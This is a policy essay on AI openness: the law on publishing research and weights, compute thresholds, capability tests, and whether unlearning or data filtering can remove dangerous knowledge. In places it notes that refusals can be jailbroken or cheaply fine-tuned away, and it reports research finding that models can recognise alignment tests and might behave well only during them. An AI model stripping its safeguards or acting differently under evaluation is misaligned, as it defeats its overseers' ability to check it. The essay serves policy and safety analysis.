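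Attackers gain most from published research when they are capable enough to apply it but could not have discovered it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A great power with its own laboratories may learn nothing from a paper, while an incompetent criminal may be unable to use it.

That zone depends on what the author releases. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper's description, and weights help those who could not have afforded the training. This supports the division that tiered openness proposes, because a developer who publishes the idea but withholds the weights gives little to the least capable attackers. The protection may be temporary, since other researchers often write and release code for papers published without it.

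Publishing a flaw helps defenders most when it can be fixed easily and completely. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. But when a researcher published a way in 2003 to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, the only complete fix was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he was following the customs of his own field, computer security. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against a bomb.

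Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed their views on publication from computer security without checking whether they fit. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, and at first withheld the full version for fear that it would be used to write fake news and fake reviews. Critics replied, as security researchers would, that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed the model to study it. Two master's students at Brown University soon replicated it to show how easily others could do so. But society can't change its habits as easily as a company can fix a program. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and they succeeded because people recognise one another by voice, a habit nobody wants to give up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but using it would mean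 monitoring ordinary calls.

They tentatively conclude that publishing makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only deliberate misuse. Even where a paper helps attackers more than defenders, its benefits to science and the economy may outweigh the harm.

They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish anyway, and say researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is the right question for a government writing a rule for everyone under its authority. It is less helpful to a single laboratory, or to a country whose rivals will publish regardless, as Szilard discovered when the Paris team refused to join his plan.

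The examples in this debate have changed more since 2020 than the reasoning has. The main worry then was fake text and voices, which favour attackers because they exploit human habits. Much of the concern in 2026 is about models that break into computers, where defenders can often fix the weakness. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) responds to reports that the National Security Agency is considering restrictions on research that uses AI to find weaknesses in encryption. AI is now finding such weaknesses even in methods designed to resist future quantum computers. Castro argues that limiting this research would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

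He is probably right about most of it by Shevlane and Dafoe's test, because people can replace a broken cipher but will do so only if they know it is broken. Replacing encryption everywhere is much slower than repairing one program, which is a reason to warn the owners of vulnerable systems before publishing the details of an attack, but not to forbid the research. A method for designing more dangerous viruses would fail the same test, since an effective vaccine might take years or never arrive.

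### Openness and the race between developers

Bostrom worried mainly about competition rather than misuse. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more developers will be close to the front and the leader will find it harder to pause. Suppose that making a very advanced system safe took six months after it was otherwise complete. A team that did this work might lose its lead to a team that skipped it, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one will skip it. A safety measure that made the system slower would create the same problem.

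Later experience has partly confirmed this. Few people have the computing power to develop AI much further, as Scott Alexander came to accept about open weights, so open research doesn't make every reader a serious competitor. But it does help the few companies and countries with enough chips, and a leader that paused would have to worry about them.

Bostrom also considered a compromise in which developers stay open while advanced AI is distant and become closed when it gets near. Early openness does little harm, because the ideas would have spread by the critical time anyway. But a developer that reserves the right to close can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of the main attractions of openness. OpenAI's history illustrates the difficulty. In its early days it publicly promised to share everything, while Sutskever was already writing that openness should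 decrease later.

A more useful idea in Bostrom's paper is that developers can be open about some things and closed about others. He thinks they should share safety techniques freely, and he generally welcomes openness about their goals and how they govern themselves. He has more doubts about sharing source code and scientific results. Early replies took up this idea. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that many people feared only a few would have the power to create human-level AI.

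The case for keeping general AI research public is good but not overwhelming. Most papers are many steps away from any harm, outside checking is valuable, and secrecy would probably delay a capable rival by only months. The exceptions are specific results that an attacker could use almost directly and that defenders couldn't counter in time. A rule restricting only those results would be much narrower than a rule for algorithms in general and would have a better chance in court.

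### The 1985 rule on basic research

American officials have already considered a middle tier for science, between open and classified, and decided against it. In a study directive of December 1982, the White House asked officials to draft a policy for protecting scientific information that was "sensitive, but unclassified", out of worry that the Soviet Union was using American research to improve its weapons. A National Academy of Sciences panel had found that year that a good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication accounted for little of it.

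The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", which is nearly the opposite of the policy the study was meant to produce. If national security requires control, the government must classify the research. Agencies must consider whether to classify research before they award a grant, and must review their grants periodically afterwards. Scientists may conduct and report unclassified research without restriction, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

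Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone in a dispute that had run since 1976. Another article of the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that a careful reading revealed a loophole. The exception for statutes is large, because it allows restrictions under both export controls and the Atomic Energy Act.

Universities still rely on the directive. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) cites it as the source of the principle that fundamental research should be exempt from "deemed export" rules, which treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

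NSDD-189 supports the open publication that tiered openness calls for, but it offers no model for grading research by danger. A government that followed it couldn't restrict unclassified AI papers to vetted readers unless Congress passed a law. The directive also covers less of AI than of most sciences. It applies to federally funded work at universities and laboratories, and it defines fundamental research as work that scientists ordinarily publish. That definition excludes proprietary research, which includes most of the work behind the leading models. A later president could replace NSDD-189 because it is a presidential directive.

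### Algorithms, weights and the Bernstein case

Anyone the government forbids from publishing an AI paper can invoke the First Amendment, which bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The Supreme Court has never decided whether software counts as speech. Mark and Scher predict that courts would protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not the model's weights.

Legal objections to restricting AI research rest mainly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who challenged the export rules on encryption in the 1990s. Under those rules, he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, or his academic paper describing it anywhere foreigners could read them. He argued that this left him unable to teach his own work, present it at conferences or discuss it online. A district court ruled in 1996 that his code was speech, and he won again on appeal in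 1999.

In Mark and Scher's reading, the appeals court protected Snuffle because Bernstein used it to communicate with other researchers, but did not extend that protection to object code, the form of a program that only a machine reads. They think training algorithms resemble Bernstein's code, because engineers write them in readable text, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses. Weights are more like object code, because nobody discusses a model's billions of numbers one by one, and the numbers instruct a computer instead of expressing an idea to a person.

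If this is right, the Constitution protects research but not weights, which is almost exactly the division supporters of tiered openness want. But the prediction about weights is less certain than the one about algorithms. Some researchers study weights to learn how models work, and may publish them for others to study. The First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, and a downloaded model can answer questions on almost any subject. Mark and Scher themselves advise lawmakers to assume that AI models will receive a high level of protection.

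They also point out that *Bernstein* does not bind other courts, because the dispute ended before the Supreme Court could consider it. Later judges have often accepted that code is partly speech and still upheld restrictions on what it does. For example, an engineer charged with illegally exporting software for simulating nuclear reactions argued that code is speech, and a court let the charge stand. Courts have also upheld limits on files for making untraceable guns.

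### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it is published. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional and judge them more strictly than punishment after publication. The leading modern example is the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing a history of the Vietnam War. The government lost, even though the history was classified. The test from that case is whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

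Mark and Scher conclude that the government would have to meet this test whenever it used a scheme for classifying AI research to stop someone from publishing. In September 2025, they thought the government would struggle to do so because it had no demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to an exploding bomb. Even with stronger evidence of danger, it would have trouble showing that the harm was "direct". A paper on more efficient training would cause harm only if someone used it to build a dangerous model and someone else then misused that model. A paper with working instructions for attacking a hospital's computers would come much closer to meeting the test.

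The government would find it easier to defend a licence requirement for releasing models. Mark and Scher describe how courts would probably treat the main options.

| What the government does | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| Forbids publication of a research result | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
| Requires a licence for models, with tests of what they say | A compelling interest, and a rule that restricts little more speech than necessary |
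| Requires a licence for models, with tests of what they do | An important interest, and a rule substantially related to it |

A licensing system could also be a prior restraint. To survive in court, it would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Mark and Scher doubt that regulators can always separate a model's expression from its function, because a language model functions by producing text. A test for whether a model produces instructions for a biological weapon looks like a test of speech. They still think courts might uphold such a rule, citing a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government ban even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States.

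### The H-bomb article

Only one court has directly considered whether the government can enforce the born-secret rule against a publisher. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist and activist, wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance, but he had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who helped invent the bomb. He wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was keeping citizens out of a debate that concerned them.

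The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication of Morland's article. According to Princeton CITP, the government acknowledged that his information was publicly available, but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge, with some apprehension, temporarily banned publication. He reasoned that the right to free speech couldn't extend to information that might destroy the right to life.

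Then another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on it. Wilson notes that Morland's article also raised the question of whether the government had leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress his drawings. By suing, the government publicly confirmed that a journalist's guess was accurate, much as the sentence missing from the Smyth Report had shown Soviet readers where to look.

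Supporters of restriction can cite the case to show that a judge may stop publication when the possible harm is nuclear war, but it is poor evidence that such an order would work. The ban failed once one more publisher had the information, and AI researchers can post a paper online within minutes.

Prosecuting people after they publish is also difficult, because the government may have to reveal more secrets to prove in open court that a disclosure was harmful. Officials therefore often deal with leaks through internal discipline, which is useless against a researcher who has never worked for the government.

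### Why Congress would have to act

No federal agency now has the power to classify privately produced AI research in general or to license AI models. Mark and Scher argue that only Congress could grant that power. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Court used this doctrine in 2022 to strike down a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. In 2024, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law.

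President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for securing military supplies. Nobody challenged the order in court before his successor revoked it. Mark and Scher think a future president would be unwise to rely on the act again, because a law for obtaining scarce goods is a weak legal basis for a rule against distributing software.

A new agency might also be too slow. An important regulation usually goes through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. These steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule, and the agency might have to repeat much of the process whenever its tests became outdated. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these steps. That would reduce the delay but worsen another legal problem, because a licensing system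 that restricts speech needs clear standards. If officials can change the standards quickly, without comment or review, developers will find them harder to know and judges will find them harder to trust.

### Nuclear secrets in a language model

Congress has already acted on one subject, nuclear weapons information. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, writing for Princeton CITP, argue that its born-secret rule could apply to a language model. Giving a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb might well count as communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had assembled them entirely from public sources. The government made essentially the same complaint about Morland, and language models are very good at combining scattered facts.

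The government has already applied this rule to work done without AI. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information to show how easy it was, and the government classified his work. Zhang and Henderson expect more such cases as models reach the level of a physics student.

The Atomic Energy Act may treat open and closed models differently. A closed model's developer can filter its answers, so perhaps only a particular answer containing restricted nuclear information would be secret. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. If they could then extract such information, the weights themselves might be secret from the moment the model learned it. Publishing the weights could then be a crime, and the attorney general could ask a court to block the release in advance. No court has yet applied the Act in this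 way.

The crime also requires intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. In the *Progressive* case, the judge seemed to accept that the magazine had such a reason once he had decided the article was dangerous. Zhang and Henderson think a court might reason the same way about an AI company, especially one that had publicly warned of the risk. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in October 2024 that it believed models were substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. This creates a bad incentive, because a company that studies and reports the danger could be in a worse legal position than one that never studied it.

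Testing whether a model reveals weapons secrets is also awkward, because someone has to ask it for them. Employees without a clearance can't reliably tell a real secret from a plausible mistake, and if they obtained a real one, they might be holding Restricted Data. Companies therefore need help from government experts who know the secrets. Zhang and Henderson note that informal conversations with officials may be enough for a few large laboratories but not for the smaller developers that will follow. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process for testing. The tests should cover open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, and systems that could reconstruct a secret through their own research.

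The Act could also weaken state laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The governor vetoed it. If he had signed it, a developer might have argued that only the federal government can control nuclear information, because the Act contains no clause preserving state laws on the subject. That argument would apply only to the nuclear part of such a law. States could still try to regulate models that help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which have no equivalent of the born-secret rule.

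American law on dangerous knowledge is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons, where it is least needed. Someone who gets a bomb design from a chatbot still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas an attacker who gets working code for a cyberattack needs very little else. Zhang and Henderson doubt whether governments should rely on restricting information at all. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, it may be better to focus on the later steps that turn knowledge into a weapon.

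## Where to draw the line between open and restricted models

A law that restricts only dangerous models needs a way to identify them. Regulators can measure how much computing went into a model, test what it can do, or estimate how much it adds to what people could do without it. All three methods work poorly for a model that is harmless when released but becomes dangerous later.

### Counting operations

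A compute threshold is a rule that applies to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, so regulators can step in before there is a model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours thresholds for this reason, and because a count of operations is hard to dispute.

A common rule of thumb gives the estimate:

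operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the total is

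6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report models above 10²⁶, so it would not have covered this model. No one has shown that models become dangerous at either threshold.

A fixed threshold for training compute can end up covering too many models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a rule written for a few exceptional models soon applies to many ordinary ones. The threshold can also cover too few models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

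### How soon a threshold goes out of date

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) estimates how quickly the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls. Ho's best guess is that it falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to the example above.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until an equally capable model needs less than 10²⁵ operations | Operations needed after three years |
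|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 22 months | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 3.6 × 10²² |
| 50-fold | 4 months | 2.9 × 10²⁰ |

If Ho's best guess is right, the EU's threshold would stop covering new models of this ability after about seven months, and building one would be a small project after three years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week. At that rate, the same chips could by then train a model as capable as the example in under a month.

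These figures are shaky, as Ho admits. Researchers have few models to compare, and companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about tenfold a year, but from comparisons that range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it describes the method as quite unreliable.

Small developers may also save less than the average. Ho cites an experiment in which a newer network design needed about 6 times less computing than an older one in a tiny training run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. Much of the saving probably comes from better data, some of it written by stronger models. In one early case of distillation, a smaller model kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the computing. Distillation is possible only after someone else has paid to train the teacher.

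Progress may have sped up since Ho wrote. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who work at the AI testing organisation METR, analyse OpenAI's figures for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), they calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Some of the speed-up may come from larger training runs instead of better methods.

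Regulators could keep lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests doing so whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing power than the previous best. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this can't continue forever, because people could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors.

Developers can also get around a threshold without any new discovery. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several methods, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, or using more computing for each answer. A system that attempts a problem many times or reasons at length might need only 10²⁴ training operations to do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* still recommends thresholds as a first screen, and that seems the right use for them. They can exempt most models from testing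 with little effort, as long as nobody treats a low operation count as proof of safety.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on loss. Companies would promise not to pass a given level until they could better understand and monitor their models, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss measures the model itself, so a developer could not avoid the limit by training more efficiently. But it measures only the first stage of training. Models learn much of their skill at science and programming in a later stage, reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. OpenAI also measured loss on its own code, which other companies can't use for comparison.

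### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures a model's abilities more directly. Before release, a developer gives the model tasks from a dangerous field and compares its results with a level set in advance. For hacking, testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. For biology, they use tasks related to creating a biological threat. Some also test alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intended.

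Companies decide for themselves where to draw the line, and the results can look arbitrary. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. This shows that developers had no common standard for deciding what to publish, but it doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons.

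Specialists also disagree about what to look for. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biology. The National Academies studied specialised design tools and concluded that they couldn't create a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation studied general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance. Both organisations agreed that misusing the systems of the time still required a lot of expertise, but a regulator who read only one report might have tested the wrong kind of model.

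Even a well-chosen test can miss an ability. The model may refuse a task it could do, and users can train that refusal away if the weights are open. Testers may give the model fewer tools or less time than a determined attacker would. They also can't test for a danger that nobody has thought of, which is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would not use capability tests as the main trigger for restrictions.

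Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that can spot an alignment test could behave well only during the test, so a good result is weaker evidence than it used to be. These findings don't show that any model has hidden a dangerous ability.

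In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary measurement is also becoming harder. They studied abilities useful for AI research, at which current models are improving quickly.

Tests can also exaggerate what a model can do. Another entry in METR's *Notes* reports that recent AI agents wrote code changes that passed a popular programming test, but the software's maintainers would not accept about half of them. Similarly, a model that does well in hacking exercises may fail against a real network that people are defending. A regulator who relied only on such exercises would restrict some models needlessly.

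### Comparing a release with what people already have

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools. Withholding a model protects nobody if it only repeats what is in a library book or if a foreign developer has already published an equally capable model.

The US government took this approach in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported on open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, but did not rule them out later and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks. That judgement is now mostly of historical interest, since the models of 2024 were far worse at hacking than today's.

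OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its own open-weight model, GPT-OSS, in 2025. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

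The comparison with o3 would not be enough by itself, because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 and cut off their access. It is reassuring only because o3 was also below the danger level. The comparison with other open models is more relevant to marginal risk, since anyone could already download those models.

But small increases in what attackers can do add up over successive releases. Suppose a regulator permits any release that makes attackers no more than 10% more effective than the best existing open model does. After seven such releases, attackers could be almost twice as effective (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), even though every developer followed the rule. The regulator could instead compare each model with what was available on a fixed date, but it would then restrict some models for abilities that anyone can already download, which would achieve nothing.

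Which of these baselines is better depends on whether other developers follow the same rule. If they do, a fixed date prevents the slow rise in danger, but otherwise it mostly disadvantages the developers who comply.

### Tiers of access, and a club of approved organisations

Most proposals combine these tests. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes that government AI safety institutes set risk thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer would have to show that a model was safe enough before publishing it. One way to do this is with a "safety case", a structured argument that links precise claims about a model to evidence.

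Under the scheme proposed by Özcan and colleagues, anyone could still download most models, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones. If a leading model exceeded the threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. UK Biobank already controls access to medical data in a similar way. Other researchers could run experiments on a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues also ask whether some future models will be too capable for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

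This is a sensible range of options, but it lacks thresholds, so two governments could adopt the scheme and put the same model in different tiers. The tier that lets researchers download a model also depends on all of them keeping the weights secure, because a single leak would permanently move the model into the open tier.

A proposal called Regulated Source, modelled on the IAEA, draws the line between organisations instead of between models. A public regulator would set transparent standards for using AI and for the conduct of the organisations that build it. Any organisation that met the standards could get access to restricted code and knowledge, and the regulator could require them to share their work with one another. Companies would then gain less by racing ahead alone, because their rivals would soon have the same methods.

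The IAEA cannot make companies share technology, so Regulated Source resembles it only in part. The proposal also lacks a test for which code and knowledge the regulator should restrict, which is the hardest question. Its main attraction is that it is meant to prevent both careless release and control by a few companies, but these aims conflict because every new member is another place from which a model could leak.

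### Mandatory tests and the EU's rules

Amodei's July 2026 statement for Anthropic offers a simpler criterion, which is whether a model has dangerous capabilities. He calls open-weight models without them a public good. He wants all sufficiently capable models tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks, but would exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities. He rejects a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

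The criterion has the advantage of treating openness as harmless until someone finds a reason for concern. But "sufficiently capable" needs a definition, and regulators would probably have to start with a compute threshold or general benchmarks. Amodei also accepts that the tests would work only if they were global. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since it would be in danger too.

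The EU's AI Act already sets up a system of this kind. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid its safety duties by publishing the weights.

A voluntary code published in July 2025 helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues report that it recommends core safety measures for both open and closed models. Because developers can't easily monitor an open model after release, the code puts more emphasis for these models on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on them. Özcan and colleagues still worry that in practice regulators might examine closed models closely but equally capable open ones only lightly.

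### The American threshold is secret

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 (*Executive Order 14409*, Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

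Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified, and that officials will share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House decided not to publish the framework for the reviews, and when officials showed it to companies in August, they did not let anyone photograph it. According to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), companies still didn't know in September exactly which models counted, and one source summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean".

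If the tests were public, developers could train their models to do well on them and attackers could learn what the government can detect. But a secret threshold makes it hard for companies to know whether their models are covered, just as companies struggled under Restricted Data to tell where civil enrichment ended and weapons secrets began. The consequences are milder here because the reviews are voluntary, and a company that is unsure can ask the government whether its model counts. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that voluntary reviews could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

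The framework's largest gap is its deliberate exclusion of open models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026), it covers only closed-source models and explicitly does not restrict open models once they have been released. The government therefore reviews models that developers can still correct, but not open models, which nobody can recall. This might make sense if open models stayed far behind closed ones, but recently they have been only months behind.

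### Models that become dangerous after release

A developer might test an open model, find nothing dangerous and publish the weights. A year later, someone could make the model capable of helping with a serious attack by fine-tuning it on better data, connecting it to new tools or letting it work longer on each problem. The proposals offer few ways to respond at that point.

| Proposal or rule | What could happen next |
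|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues' tiers | A host could close a sandbox, but nobody could recall downloaded copies |
| Regulated Source | The regulator could tighten its standards, but members would already have the code |
| Anthropic's mandatory tests | The statement asks only for tests before release |
| EU AI Act | A person who changes the model substantially could take on a developer's duties |
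| US order of June 2026 | Its framework leaves open models out |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | Governments would ban large amounts of further training |

The EU and draft treaty rules on later changes to a model apply only to big changes. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its legal provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the 400-billion-parameter example, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The draft treaty would ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further, which is about ten weeks' work for the 16 chips mentioned earlier. People can remove a model's safeguards with far less computing, as the $200 experiment on Llama 2 showed.

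The developer of a closed model can still suspend access to it after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration required Anthropic to do this for a model with advanced hacking abilities. Nobody could carry out such an order for an open-weight model, because the copies are on other people's computers.

Nuclear inspectors can return to a plant and measure the same uranium again, so a mistake in one inspection need not be permanent. A test of an open-weight model, however, has to remain correct for as long as anyone keeps a copy, because the developer can't recall the weights after release.

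An old open model often adds no risk, because by the time someone has made it dangerous, attackers may prefer a better, newer one. Some defenders of open models might use this to justify a release, but the newer model then poses the risk, and its developer could use the same excuse.

Testers can prepare for improvements made after a model's release by first trying to make it as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS. This covers only the methods they know about, so they would also need a safety margin, perhaps a large one, for methods that don't exist yet. If extra computing when a model is used can replace a hundredfold difference in training, as *Beyond Training* suggests, a compute threshold with enough margin would have to be a hundred times lower than one based on today's methods, and would restrict many models that never become dangerous. A smaller margin might be enough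 if developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training, because an attacker would then have much more to add. Developers could also offer a model through a hosted service for some months before publishing its weights, so that outside users find abilities the testers missed while the developer can still withdraw it.

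## Whether dangerous knowledge can be taken out of a general model

A developer could publish a model's weights with much less worry if the model had never acquired dangerous knowledge. Klyman and Piliero doubted in 2024 that this was possible, because they saw no narrow capability that separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. Researchers have since trained models with and without dangerous material and compared the results. They can keep rare facts about viruses out of a small model, but the Chinese company Moonshot had much less success reducing a large model's ability to hack.

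### Why refusals and unlearning don't last

A language model gains most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In a later, much shorter stage, developers reward the model for declining harmful requests. This refusal training changes the model's answers but doesn't reward erasing the facts behind them. Refusals and filters make dangerous answers less likely, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains, but the knowledge stays in the model. A determined user may find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals. If the weights are open, anyone can also cheaply train the refusals away.

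Developers have therefore tried to remove the knowledge itself from finished models, an approach called unlearning. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word whenever a text concerns a forbidden subject. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of such text. These methods work fairly well against people who can only type questions, but not against people who can change the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most several hundred steps of retraining, each a round of adjustments to the weights, consistently undid the existing methods. The paper didn't test TAR, a method designed to withstand retraining, partly because earlier researchers had found that it struggled to do so and damaged the model's other abilities.

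Even retraining on harmless text can undo unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and trained them further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, and the protection quickly failed. A company that trained such a model on its own documents might restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

The likely explanation is that unlearning hides knowledge more than it erases it. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and others, who concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. An unlearning method only has to make the model do badly on hazardous text, and it is probably easier to train the model not to use the knowledge in its answers than to remove it. The speed of recovery supports this, because a model that lacked the facts would have to relearn them from scratch, which takes much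 more than a few hundred steps.

### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried data filtering instead, which means leaving hazardous material out of the data a model is first trained on. They designed a two-stage filter to remove material on biological threats.

First, the researchers used an existing language model to extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A simple program then searched every document in the training data for these terms. About 92% contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a classifier examined the rest. This small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text, estimated how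 likely each document was to be hazardous. The filter discarded those above a set level. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model, because the word search had already cleared most documents.

For the main training data, the researchers used only the word list. They discarded every document that contained two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the data. They used the classifier only in a milder version of the filter, for the last 9% or so of the training text. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they probably threw out a lot of harmless medical text.

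They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens for each. By the usual rule of thumb, training each model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the computing in the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version, in which a model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice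 version, though circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge more than filtering did.

Filtering had its biggest advantage when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. Training on encyclopedia articles had no effect on them either.

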